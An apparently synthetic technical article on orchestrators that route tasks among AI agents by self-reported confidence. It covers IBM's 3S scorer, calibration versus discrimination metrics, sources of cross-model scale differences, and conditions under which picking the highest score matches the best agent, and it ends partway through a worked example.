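# Routing by self-reported confidence: calibration when different AI agents score themselves differently

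## How an orchestrator chooses agents by the confidence they report

Many AI assistants combine smaller programs behind a single chat window, and the system has to decide which program handles each message. *A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation* (Rizk, Bhandwalder and colleagues, 2020) describes Travelbot, a prototype built at IBM Research to handle requests for business travel. When a manager types "Approve John Smith's request", Travelbot forwards the sentence to all its programs. One makes small talk, one looks up employees' publications, one answers questions about pending travel applications, one submits and approves applications, and others price flights, draw charts and set up alerts. Each program returns a score for how well it can respond, and in the simplest version Travelbot chooses the program with the highest score. Here that should be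 the program that approves applications, although the one that answers questions about them may also match "John Smith" and "request" well.

An agent here is any model or program that receives a task and returns an answer or performs an action. The orchestrator is the component that decides which agent acts or whose answer the system uses, and routing is that decision. Each agent returns a self-reported confidence, which is a number for its own chance of being right or suitable, however the agent computed it. When a language model writes this number as text, such as "85", the usual term is verbalized confidence.

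Comparing the agents' reported confidence scores is one of the simplest routing rules. It relies on 0.8 from one agent meaning roughly the same as 0.8 from another, but nothing in the setup itself ensures that it does.

### The 3S orchestrator

The IBM group named its orchestrator 3S after its three steps of scoring, selecting and sequencing. *A Conversational Digital Assistant for Intelligent Process Automation* (Rizk, Isahagian and colleagues, 2020) gives the algorithm and its formulas.

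An agent that joins the system must accept the user's words and the current state of the conversation. It must return a response, an updated state, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a flag called stickiness, which is 1 if the agent acted in the previous turn and is waiting for the user's reply, and 0 otherwise. It also needs a preview mode, in which it works out its response without changing anything outside itself, and an execute mode, in which it acts. Without the preview, one message from the manager could set off several programs at once. The IBM group counts even looking up a loan applicant's credit score as a change outside the agent, because repeated look-ups harm the applicant.

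Write u for the user's message and a₁ to aₙ for the agents. The orchestrator broadcasts u, and each agent aᵢ returns its confidence cᵢ, its stickiness κᵢ and its preview response rᵢ:

(cᵢ, κᵢ, rᵢ) = fᵢ(u)

The scorer then turns the first two into a single score, sᵢ = g(cᵢ, κᵢ). The function g can be anything from the identity, which passes the confidence through untouched, to a statistical model that rescales it. The scorer that the IBM group describes adopting takes the larger of the two values:

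sᵢ = max(cᵢ, κᵢ)

Since κᵢ is either 0 or 1, an agent in the middle of a conversation gets a score of 1 whatever its confidence, and every other agent keeps the confidence it reported. This is useful in a loan assistant built on the same framework. A loan officer asks it to process an application for $3,000, the agent that applies the bank's rules asks for the credit score, and the officer types "400". That number alone gives the agents little basis for confidence, but it goes to the agent that asked because that agent has a score of 1. The drawback is that a user who changes the subject halfway through still reaches the old agent, unless another agent reports a confidence of 1.

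Next comes the selector. In the IBM experiments it picks the agent with the highest score among those above a minimum T:

selected agent = the aᵢ with the largest sᵢ, provided sᵢ > T

The threshold T catches requests outside the assistant's scope. For example, every agent in a travel assistant should report confidence below T for a message about football. A variant keeps the best K agents instead of one, and the sequencer, the last step, then decides the order in which they run and in which the user sees their responses. Order matters when one agent uses another's output. In the loan assistant, one agent extracts figures from a PDF of the application, and the rules agent then uses them to recommend approval or rejection.

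A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. T is 0.4, the approving agent reports 0.82, the agent that answers questions about applications reports 0.74, and the small-talk agent reports 0.10. The approving agent wins by 0.08. If a different team had built the question-answering agent with a tool that gives higher scores, that agent might report 0.90 for the same match. It would then win, and the manager who asked for an approval would get a count of John Smith's applications.

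Rizk and colleagues write that the scorer has to normalise confidences, that is, make them comparable, wherever independent developers or different frameworks compute them differently. Yet the scorer they adopted doesn't normalise them, because taking the maximum with a flag leaves every other score unchanged. The earlier Travelbot paper by Rizk and colleagues makes the stronger claim that 3S is robust enough to handle the noise that independent development brings. The evidence for this is a set of sample conversations in two applications, with no count of how often the orchestrator chose the right agent.

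*Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020), a third paper with authors from the same group, is more careful about calibration. It argues that letting every agent respond first keeps the agents' design largely independent of the orchestrator "as long as the confidences are calibrated". A footnote suggests calibrating them by learning a normaliser from the agents' previews over time. In the paper's pseudocode, the default scorer again returns each confidence unchanged. It gives 0 to any agent without a preview mode, so such an agent can never clear a positive threshold.

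The papers also differ on what the number means. Rizk and colleagues use it to express how well the agent understood the input and how relevant its response is. Sreedharan and colleagues treat it as the probability that the agent can do something useful with the input. Only the second definition lets anyone check the number by counting successes. The contract sets the number's range but leaves its meaning to whoever builds the agent.

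### Choosing before or after the agents respond

3S is a posterior orchestrator, which chooses after hearing from the agents. An a priori orchestrator chooses beforehand, based on the request and what it knows about the agents' abilities. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the literature on language model routing, makes the same distinction using the terms pre-generation and post-generation routing.

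In principle the posterior approach should do at least as well, because it can use everything the a priori approach uses, plus whatever the agents return. Upadhyay, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *A Bandit Approach to Posterior Dialog Orchestration Under a Budget*, a forerunner of the 3S work. Clarke, Peper and colleagues (2022), in *One Agent To Rule Them All*, compared the two approaches on 19 commercial assistants, including Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and Ford's in-car assistant Adasa. They collected 5,550 requests, sent each one to all 19 agents, and had crowd workers mark the responses that best answered it. On test requests that at least one agent could answer, the best classifier that saw only the request picked a successful agent 61.9% of the time. A model that read each response together with the request reached 83.6%. With only the four largest agents in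 the pool, the figures were 69.0% and 79.7%, so adding agents lowered the first method's accuracy and raised the second's.

Both kinds of score in that experiment came from models that Clarke and colleagues trained, not from the agents. The result is good evidence for waiting to choose until the agents have responded, but it doesn't show whether the agents' own scores would have guided the choice equally well.

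If every agent must produce a preview, every agent has to run on every request, and the user waits for the slowest. Some agents also call outside services that charge by the request, as Upadhyay and colleagues point out. The usual remedy is a hybrid, in which an a priori filter draws up a shortlist and only the agents on it produce a preview. Amazon designed something close to this for Alexa, whose add-on programs, called skills, come from outside developers. According to Amazon's *Improve Alexa Skill Discovery and Name Free Use of Your Skill*, Alexa queries only the skills that are likely to handle a request. The skill's reply is a very coarse self-report. In *Implement CanFulfillIntentRequest for Name-free Interactions*, Amazon tells developers to return YES if the skill understands every detail and can fulfil the whole request, NO if it cannot understand the request, and MAYBE for cases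 in between. Amazon describes these guidelines as suggestions rather than strict rules, so one developer may return YES where another would return MAYBE.

A platform can avoid part of the problem by computing all the scores itself. Oracle's *Tune Routing Behavior* describes a digital assistant that applies its own language-processing algorithms to each skill's training data and compares the results with a confidence threshold and a required winning margin. This may still not produce a single winner. For the input "what is my balance", Oracle's *Description of the illustration disambiguation-intent-calls.png* lists a finance skill at 100%, a retail skill that reports gift-card balances at 100%, and a pizza skill at 33.31%. The 40% threshold removes the pizza skill, but the other two remain tied.

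### Why designers rely on self-reports

Computing every score centrally requires access to every agent's training data, which an orchestrator often lacks. The makers of most commercial assistants keep the workings secret. Large collections of language-model agents present a milder form of the same difficulty. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a central controller would need an accurate picture of what each agent knows, which is unrealistic once the agents manage thousands of files between them. In the paper's system, the main agent posts a request on a shared board, and each helper agent decides whether it can contribute. This raised end-to-end success by a relative 13% to 57% over the best competing method. However, the helpers assess themselves only with a yes or no, and the main agent reads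 their replies before using them, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of self-reports alone.

Self-reports also make it easy to add agents. A new agent in 3S needs only an address and a contract, whereas a trained router may need information about the agent first. This advantage has shrunk, as the routers surveyed by Moslem and Kelleher show. EmbedLLM, which learns a numerical profile of each model to predict which will answer correctly, needs retraining when a model joins. But ICL-Router needs only the new model's results on a representative set of queries, and GraphRouter can generalise to new models without retraining. Self-reports still have the advantage of requiring no test run, but this lack of testing is also the reason to be wary of them.

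Self-reported confidence also takes little extra computation. A language model can write its confidence alongside its answer in a single generation, and the orchestrator needs no access to the model's internals, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* when comparing verbalized confidence with the alternatives. Estimating confidence by drawing several answers and checking how far they agree multiplies the computation needed. But self-reporting saves computation only on the confidence estimate. An orchestrator that polls five agents and uses one answer must still run all five.

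### Three uses of one number

The 3S selector uses confidence scores in the most direct way, by choosing the agent with the highest one. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common design in current systems where several language models work on a problem together. In the version the paper examines, every agent reads the shared transcript and returns a candidate answer with a confidence score. The router picks the agent with the highest score, using a fixed rule for ties, and that agent then writes the next public message. According to the paper, the design is appealing because one self-report seems to serve both as a rule for choosing the speaker and as an estimate of uncertainty.

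Weighted voting uses the scores of all the agents. The orchestrator adds up the confidence behind each distinct answer and takes the answer with the largest total. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, writes the total for an answer y as

s(y) = Σ cᵢ, summed over the agents i that gave the answer y

where, in his method, the orchestrator first corrects each cᵢ in the light of that agent's past results. The two rules can disagree. If one agent answers "12" with confidence 0.95 and two others answer "15" with 0.6 and 0.5, highest-score selection returns 12 and the weighted vote returns 15, by 1.1 to 0.95. *ReConcile* (2023), which describes a round-table discussion among different language models, compared both rules with a plain majority vote and found the weighted vote the most effective of the three. It too adjusted the confidences before using them as weights. Voting needs answers that can coincide,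 which suits arithmetic better than it suits essays.

In a cascade, a cheap agent answers first, and the orchestrator passes the request to a stronger, more expensive agent if the first agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. The orchestrator doesn't need to compare scores from different agents. The saving depends on how often the cheap agent's answer is good enough, because, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out, a cascade incurs the cost of the cheap agent on every query, including those it escalates. A router that chooses before any agent runs avoids this cost when it selects the stronger agent.

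### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good an agent's confidence scores are. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the agent is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 should be correct. They discriminate well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. To compute it, one sorts the agent's answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Wang and colleagues give the formula, which in plain notation is

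ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores carry no signal.

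Suppose an agent answers twenty questions, stating 0.9 confidence on ten and 0.6 on the other ten, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the twelve right answers with each of the eight wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 24 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 24, and the other 48 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5. The agent is no more likely to be right when it states 0.9 than when it states 0.6, even though an ECE of 0.15 might look tolerable.

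ECE can improve further while the score remains just as useless. If the same agent states its average accuracy, 0.6, every time, its ECE falls to zero but its AUROC stays at 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reporting ECE alone because an agent can appear well calibrated even when its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the agent states c, the expected score is

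p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the agent states, and the second is smallest when c equals p. An agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true probability, so statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

The table below shows the three measures for four ways of scoring the same twenty answers, of which twelve are right and eight are wrong. Each stated value has its own bin.

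| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten answers and 0.6 on ten, six right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the right answers, 0.8 on the wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 |
| 1 on the right answers, 0 on the wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that states 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong has by far the worst calibration but perfect discrimination. An orchestrator that knew this pattern could read 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0, and so always tell whether the agent was right. The agent that always states 0.6 has an ECE of zero and the better Brier score of the two, but no remapping of its reports can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

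How much each property matters depends on how the scores are used. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that a score compared with a threshold need not be a probability, as long as raising the threshold removes the riskier cases first. A weighted vote adds the scores together, so their size matters as well as their order. Selecting the agent with the highest score requires the order to hold between agents, which neither an agent's AUROC nor a well-placed threshold can guarantee. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that claims 90% confidence but is less reliable than one that claims 70%. If one agent's scores are all halved, its AUROC stays the same, and a cascade can behave as before by halving its threshold. But if the orchestrator picks the highest score, that agent can no longer beat any rival that reports more than 0.5, even though its answers are just as good.

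## Where a confidence score comes from and why agents' scales differ

The table lists six common ways for an agent to arrive at its confidence score.

| Score | What the orchestrator or agent needs | What a high score most directly indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-classifier probability | The classifier's output probabilities | The request fits one of the agent's categories better than the others |
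| Retrieval score | The search engine's match score | The agent has stored text that resembles the request |
| Token probability | The model's probability for each piece of its answer | The answer is likely text for this model after this prompt |
| Probability that the answer is true | Token probabilities and a second, very short call | The model classifies its own answer as correct |
| Agreement across samples | Several full runs, text only | The model would probably give the same answer again |
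| Verbalized confidence | Text only | Whatever the prompt asked about, in principle |

### How each score works

An intent classifier sorts a request into one of a fixed list of categories, such as "check balance" or "report lost card". Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give a formula for language models that do this job. If c(y) is the probability the model gives to label y, the confidence is that label's share of the total:

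confidence(y) = c(y) / Σ c(y′), summed over all the labels y′ on the list

Dividing by the total helped most of the models tested. For Gemma-3-4B, it raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.538 to 0.748. But it makes the score depend on the agent's own list of labels. Suppose "check balance" gets 0.06 and the other labels together get 0.02, so the confidence is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. If another team's list also has "check savings balance", and that label gets 0.06 too, the confidence falls to 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43 for the same request. The division also hides that every label had a low probability, which might have been a sign that the request fitted none of them.

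A retrieval score measures how closely a request matches stored text. Microsoft's QnA Maker, a retired service that answered questions from stored question-and-answer pairs, returned this kind of score as its "confidence". Microsoft's *The confidence score of an answer* says that the same content gets slightly different scores in different regions because each region has its own search index. Microsoft's *confidence score*, a page on the successor service, calls a similar difference between test and deployed versions negligible. The difference may be small, but it occurs even with the same content and one vendor's software.

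Language models write text in pieces called tokens, and give each one a probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

One way to score an answer's confidence is to take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.6. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models on four datasets fixed and changed only the text that came before them. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, which means the order of the answers also changed, so no order-preserving rescaling could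 turn one set of scores into the other.

To get the probability that an answer is true, the system shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct, yes or no. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). On the trivia questions that Xie and colleagues used, without supporting documents, this gave AUROCs between 0.748 and 0.859 for five open models. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) got an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, from a smaller model on a harder test.

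Sakai and colleagues had more success with agreement. They drew 128 answers to each question, split them into groups of eight, and measured how spread out each group's answers were:

H = [ −Σ (n_a / g) log(n_a / g) + (K − 1) / (2g) ] / log g

Here n_a is the number of times answer a appears, g is the group size and K is the number of different answers. The second term corrects for the small sample. The confidence is 1 − H, with negative values set to zero. Eight identical answers give 1, a six-to-two split gives 0.70, and a four-to-four split gives 0.64, although at most half of those eight answers can be right. The score is useful as a weight and helped raise accuracy from 40.7% under majority voting to 42.2%. It is not a probability of being correct, because a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times still gets a confidence of 1.

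A model's verbalized confidence can differ greatly from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small instruction-tuned models and found that average verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same items. Two teams could therefore build agents on the same model and get very different scores because one team reads the token probabilities and the other asks the model for a number.

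### Scores that answer different questions

A confidence score can also be accurate but measure something other than what the router needs to know. Under Amazon's instructions to Alexa developers, a skill can state separately whether it understands each detail in a request and whether it can act on that detail. A single confidence score would merge the two answers. In Amazon's example, a skill that plays animal sounds may recognise the animal but have no audio file available at that moment, so it should answer YES to the first question and NO to the second. A food-delivery skill should answer the same way if it understands the order and the address but the delivery service can't arrive in time.

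Suppose the animal-sound skill reported only how well it understood the request, and gave 0.95 whether or not it had the file. As with the agent that always states 0.6, no rescaling could separate the two cases. With enough past results, an orchestrator could estimate how often a 0.95 from this skill leads to a sound playing. But somebody would first have to choose "a sound played" as the event to count, and the estimate would still average the two cases together.

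Having a correct answer and finishing a task are also different events. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that confidence can be calibrated at every step of a task without indicating how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent states 0.9 at each step and is right 90% of the time at each. If the failures are independent, it finishes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its tasks. If the failures all fall in the same runs, it finishes 90%. If every run has exactly one failure, it finishes none. Lin and colleagues found that step errors were correlated in real agent runs, so multiplying the step confidences isn't a safe way to estimate whole-task success, even without the overconfidence they also found late in long tasks.

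Even when a model is asked how likely its answer is to be correct, its confidence score may reflect its commitment to the answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For four models without extended reasoning, numerical confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median gap was 0.018.

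Kumaran removed the part of verbalized confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would give or withhold an answer, but predicted correctness at close to chance. This suggests that verbalized confidence contains more than evidence about correctness, so it probably doesn't predict the choice only because models withhold answers when that evidence is weak. The difference matters for routing because models vary greatly in how readily they commit to an answer. On one of the tests, the share of answers they withheld ranged from 9% to 72%.

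A contract for agents therefore has to specify which event the confidence score predicts before anyone works on the scale. For a 3S-style orchestrator, the contract might define the score as "the probability that the response in this preview will resolve the user's request". It would also need to specify who decides whether a request was resolved.

### Why models differ on the same question

Even when models interpret the confidence question the same way, they can use the scale differently. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did. An orchestrator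 that picks the highest score would choose Gemini's 100 over GPT-5.2's 95, although on these averages GPT-5.2's answer is more likely to be right.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people also favour round numbers, often to signal that a figure is approximate. But the scores models give most often tend to be high. In three open reasoning models that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high values.

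Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than 0 to 100 in every model they tried. But models adapt poorly to the range they are given. On a scale from 60 to 100, their scores still clustered near the top, so giving all agents the same scale would not make them use it the same way.

The wording of the confidence request also affects the score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared seven versions of the request, which varied the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the form of the answer. Rewording the request changed the scores more than rewording the prompt for the answer itself. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tone also matters in three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, where short cues of criticism or approval raised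 stated confidence.

The evidence on larger models is more reassuring. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions using two equivalent wordings, and the scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. However, a uniform shift doesn't affect the correlation. If one wording added 10 points to every score, the correlation would be perfect, but the agent given that wording would still be chosen more often.

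The timing of the request changes what the model can take into account. *CALIBER* writes the two cases as

before answering: P(correct | question)

after answering: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, the best confidence it can report is 0.6. After answering, it could ideally report close to 1 on the six correct attempts and close to 0 on the others. If an orchestrator compares one agent's estimate from before answering with another's from after, it is comparing a forecast about the problem with a judgement about a particular answer. In practice, waiting until after the answer usually improves the estimate only modestly. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence after answering was better calibrated and more predictive in nearly all settings, with the largest improvement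 in mathematics.

Tools can shift an agent's confidence scale even when the underlying model stays the same. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one small model on questions that they all got wrong. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.879 without tools, 0.901 with web search, and 0.948 after training to use search. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.968 without tools to 0.915 with a code interpreter and 0.868 after training to use it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results encourage unwarranted certainty, whereas running code gives definite feedback. If this holds for larger models, a search agent will tend to report higher confidence than a coding agent on questions that both get wrong.

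### How training changes confidence

Xie and colleagues argue that the training method strongly affects calibration. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and strengthens those that earn a reward. The two methods push probabilities in different directions.

Consider an ambiguous kind of request for which "approve" is the right label 70% of the time and "check status" 30%. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "approve". Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss

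−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the true frequency. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right label, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p = 1. The model collects the most reward by choosing "approve" every time, so it ends up nearly certain of a label that is right 70% of the time. Common methods such as GRPO limit the size of each update, but repeated updates still push in the same direction. Xie and colleagues expect a similar effect from DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and rewards a wider gap between them.

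Their experiment supports only part of this account. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. The original model had an ECE of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.806. Supervised fine-tuning improved these to 0.034 and 0.879, while GRPO gave 0.135 and 0.809, and DPO gave 0.117 and 0.785. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. The original model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning improved calibration, but not that reinforcement learning had damaged it. The improvement may not carry over to other tasks, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, including the yes-or-no question about the model's own answers.

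In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO produced more accurate models than supervised fine-tuning but left most confidence values close to 1, much as they were in the base model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended on correctness alone. These results suggest that rewarding only correct answers does not encourage moderate confidence and often leaves existing overconfidence in place.

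Xie and colleagues also show how this affects a fixed threshold. They had the original and supervised versions of Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever confidence fell below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the original looked up documents for 25.0% of questions and the supervised version for 1.6%. At 0.9, the figures were 30.6% and 83.5%. Moving the threshold had little effect on how often the original looked up documents because its scores were mostly near 0 or 1.

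### When confidence identifies the model

A small study from October 2026 shows how these differences can combine. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. Each model had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders, and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. The accuracy and average confidence below come from the version of the task that didn't say where the texts came from. The correlations between confidence and correctness pool four versions.

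| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Guessing would give 33%. A router that picked the more confident of Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 would usually have chosen DeepSeek, the least accurate of the six models. Each model's confidence also varied little between answers, with standard deviations of 5 to 13 points. Lee concludes that it is much easier to tell from a confidence score which model produced it than whether the answer is right.

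Lee's study used only three short texts, on one topic and in one language, repeated across more than a thousand sessions. Lee describes the texts as counter-stereotypical by design, with the youngest writer giving the most formal answer. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how these models would rank on other work. Confidence scales also differ between models of similar ability. In a Khan Academy comparison, three models had nearly equal accuracy but mean confidences of about 0.99, 0.90 and 0.82.

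## When choosing the highest score chooses the best agent

In Lee's test, routing by stated confidence would usually have selected DeepSeek V4 over the far more accurate Claude Fable 5. But choosing the highest score can't do worse than the best agent in the pool if each score equals the agent's true chance of success, given all the information available to the orchestrator.

### The guarantee and its proof

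Jeon, Jordan and Krishnamoorthy (2019) prove this result in a few lines in *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence*, an Apple paper on speech recognition. They consider a system that runs several speech recognisers on the same recording and keeps the transcript with the highest confidence.

Let cᵢ be the score that agent i reports on a task, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the agent gets the task right and 0 if it doesn't. The condition is

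P(Yᵢ = 1 | c₁, …, cₙ) = cᵢ for every agent i

This means that, among all tasks on which the agents report a particular set of scores, agent i succeeds on a share cᵢ. The orchestrator picks the agent with the largest score, so its chance of success on those tasks is max(c₁, …, cₙ). Averaging over all tasks, with E for the average, gives

accuracy of selection = E[max(c₁, …, cₙ)] ≥ E[c_k] = accuracy of agent k

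The inequality holds because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any one of them. Agent k can be any agent, including the best.

For each task, highest-score selection already picks the agent most likely to succeed, so no other rule that uses only the scores can do better. If the scores also fully reflect the request and any other information the orchestrator has, no rule based on that information can do better either.

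Selection improves on the best agent only if another agent sometimes overtakes it. With two agents, A and B,

accuracy of selection = accuracy of A + E[max(c_B − c_A, 0)]

Suppose agent A always reports 0.6, while agent B reports 0.7 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the rest. Either agent alone is right 60% of the time. If their scores meet the condition, choosing the higher score uses B on the first half and A on the rest, which raises accuracy to 65%. If A instead had a 0.8 chance of being right on every task, B would never be the better choice, and the orchestrator would gain nothing by asking for scores.

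### Why calibrating each agent separately is not enough

Ordinary calibration compares each agent's scores with its own results. The guarantee needs more, because it concerns each agent's success given all the agents' scores. The made-up agents A and B can both be perfectly calibrated and still make selection worse than using either one alone:

| B's report | Share of tasks | A is right (always reports 0.6) | B is right | Agent selected | Selection is right |
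|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 90% | 70% | B | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 50% | A | 30% |
| All tasks | 100% | 60% | 60% | | 50% |

A's two success rates average to the 60% it always reports, and B's match its reports exactly, so both agents have an ECE of zero. But the orchestrator picks A only when A's success rate is the lower of the two. Choosing the other agent each time would give a 70% success rate.

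This could happen if half the requests were routine and half unusual. A might handle routine requests very well and unusual ones badly, but report the same confidence for both. B might perform more steadily and report confidence that reflects how unusual the request is. B's score would then contain information about A's chances of success that A's own score lacks.

*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) calls this stricter property cross-calibration. A forecast is cross-calibrated if it remains correct once one also knows what the other forecasters said. The paper's forecasters all predict the same event, whereas each agent in a pool predicts its own success, but the same condition applies to agents. Agent A fails it because, when B reports 0.7, A is right 90% of the time, not 60%.

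Cross-calibration is hard to check directly. Strähl and Ziegel simulated two forecasters who each chose among five probability bands, which gives 25 combinations, some of them rare. They designed one forecaster to be cross-calibrated. A test that checked every combination gave the correct result for that forecaster in only 11% of runs with 10,000 forecasts, and in 85% of runs with a million. With five agents and the same five bands, there would be 3,125 combinations.

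The guarantee also holds under a weaker condition, that each agent's average confidence matches its accuracy both over all tasks and over the tasks on which the orchestrator selects it. The match over all tasks makes agent k's accuracy equal to E[c_k], the match over selected tasks makes the accuracy of selection equal to E[max(c₁, …, cₙ)], and the inequality follows as before. Selection is then at least as accurate as the best agent, though another rule might do better. In the example, agent A meets the condition over all tasks but not over the tasks on which it is selected, where it reports 0.6 and is right 30% of the time. A log of past choices and outcomes would show this mismatch.

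*StartLux-Decision* (2026) considers a related case, in which a single model answers some questions immediately and reasons about others first. Calibrating the score overall only makes it match a weighted average of the two routes' accuracies, so one route can be less accurate than the score if the other is more accurate. The paper concludes that the score must be calibrated given whatever information determined which answer the system returned.

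The same difficulty arises when a person decides whether to follow an AI's advice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that the best policy may require the person to trust some lower-confidence predictions more than some higher-confidence ones. Calibrating the AI's confidence separately at each level of the person's own confidence is enough to fix this. For two agents, A and B, this would mean calibrating A's scores separately for each score that B reports.

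Separate calibration may still work well in practice. Jeon and colleagues tested all 502 combinations of two or more recognisers from a set of nine that Siri had used at different times. Selecting by raw score made more word errors than the best recogniser in the combination in 392 cases (78.1%). After they calibrated each recogniser on its own past results, selection beat the best recogniser in all 502. These results are far from independent, because the combinations draw on the same nine recognisers and test recordings, but they show that a failure like that of agents A and B isn't inevitable.

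### Offset and discrimination

An agent's chance of being selected for having the highest score depends on its offset (the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy) and its discrimination (how well its scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones). The offset raises or lowers that chance on every task. Correcting the offset is useful mainly because it lets the orchestrator use the discrimination.

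An orchestrator can't correct for differences in offset by applying the same strictly increasing function g to every agent's score. Since g(cᵢ) > g(cⱼ) exactly when cᵢ > cⱼ, the same agent still wins. Squaring all the scores has no effect on the choice, and neither does applying a single strictly increasing correction curve fitted to the whole pool. To change which agent wins, the orchestrator has to adjust different agents' scores differently. A shared correction can still matter when scores are compared with a threshold or used as weights in a vote.

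Two more made-up agents, X and Y, are each right on 70% of tasks. X reports 0.95 on half the tasks and is right on 90% of those, and reports 0.85 on the other half and is right on 50%. Y always reports 0.80 and is right on 70% of the tasks in each half. Raw selection always picks X, because even X's lower score is above 0.80, so selection is also right on 70% of tasks.

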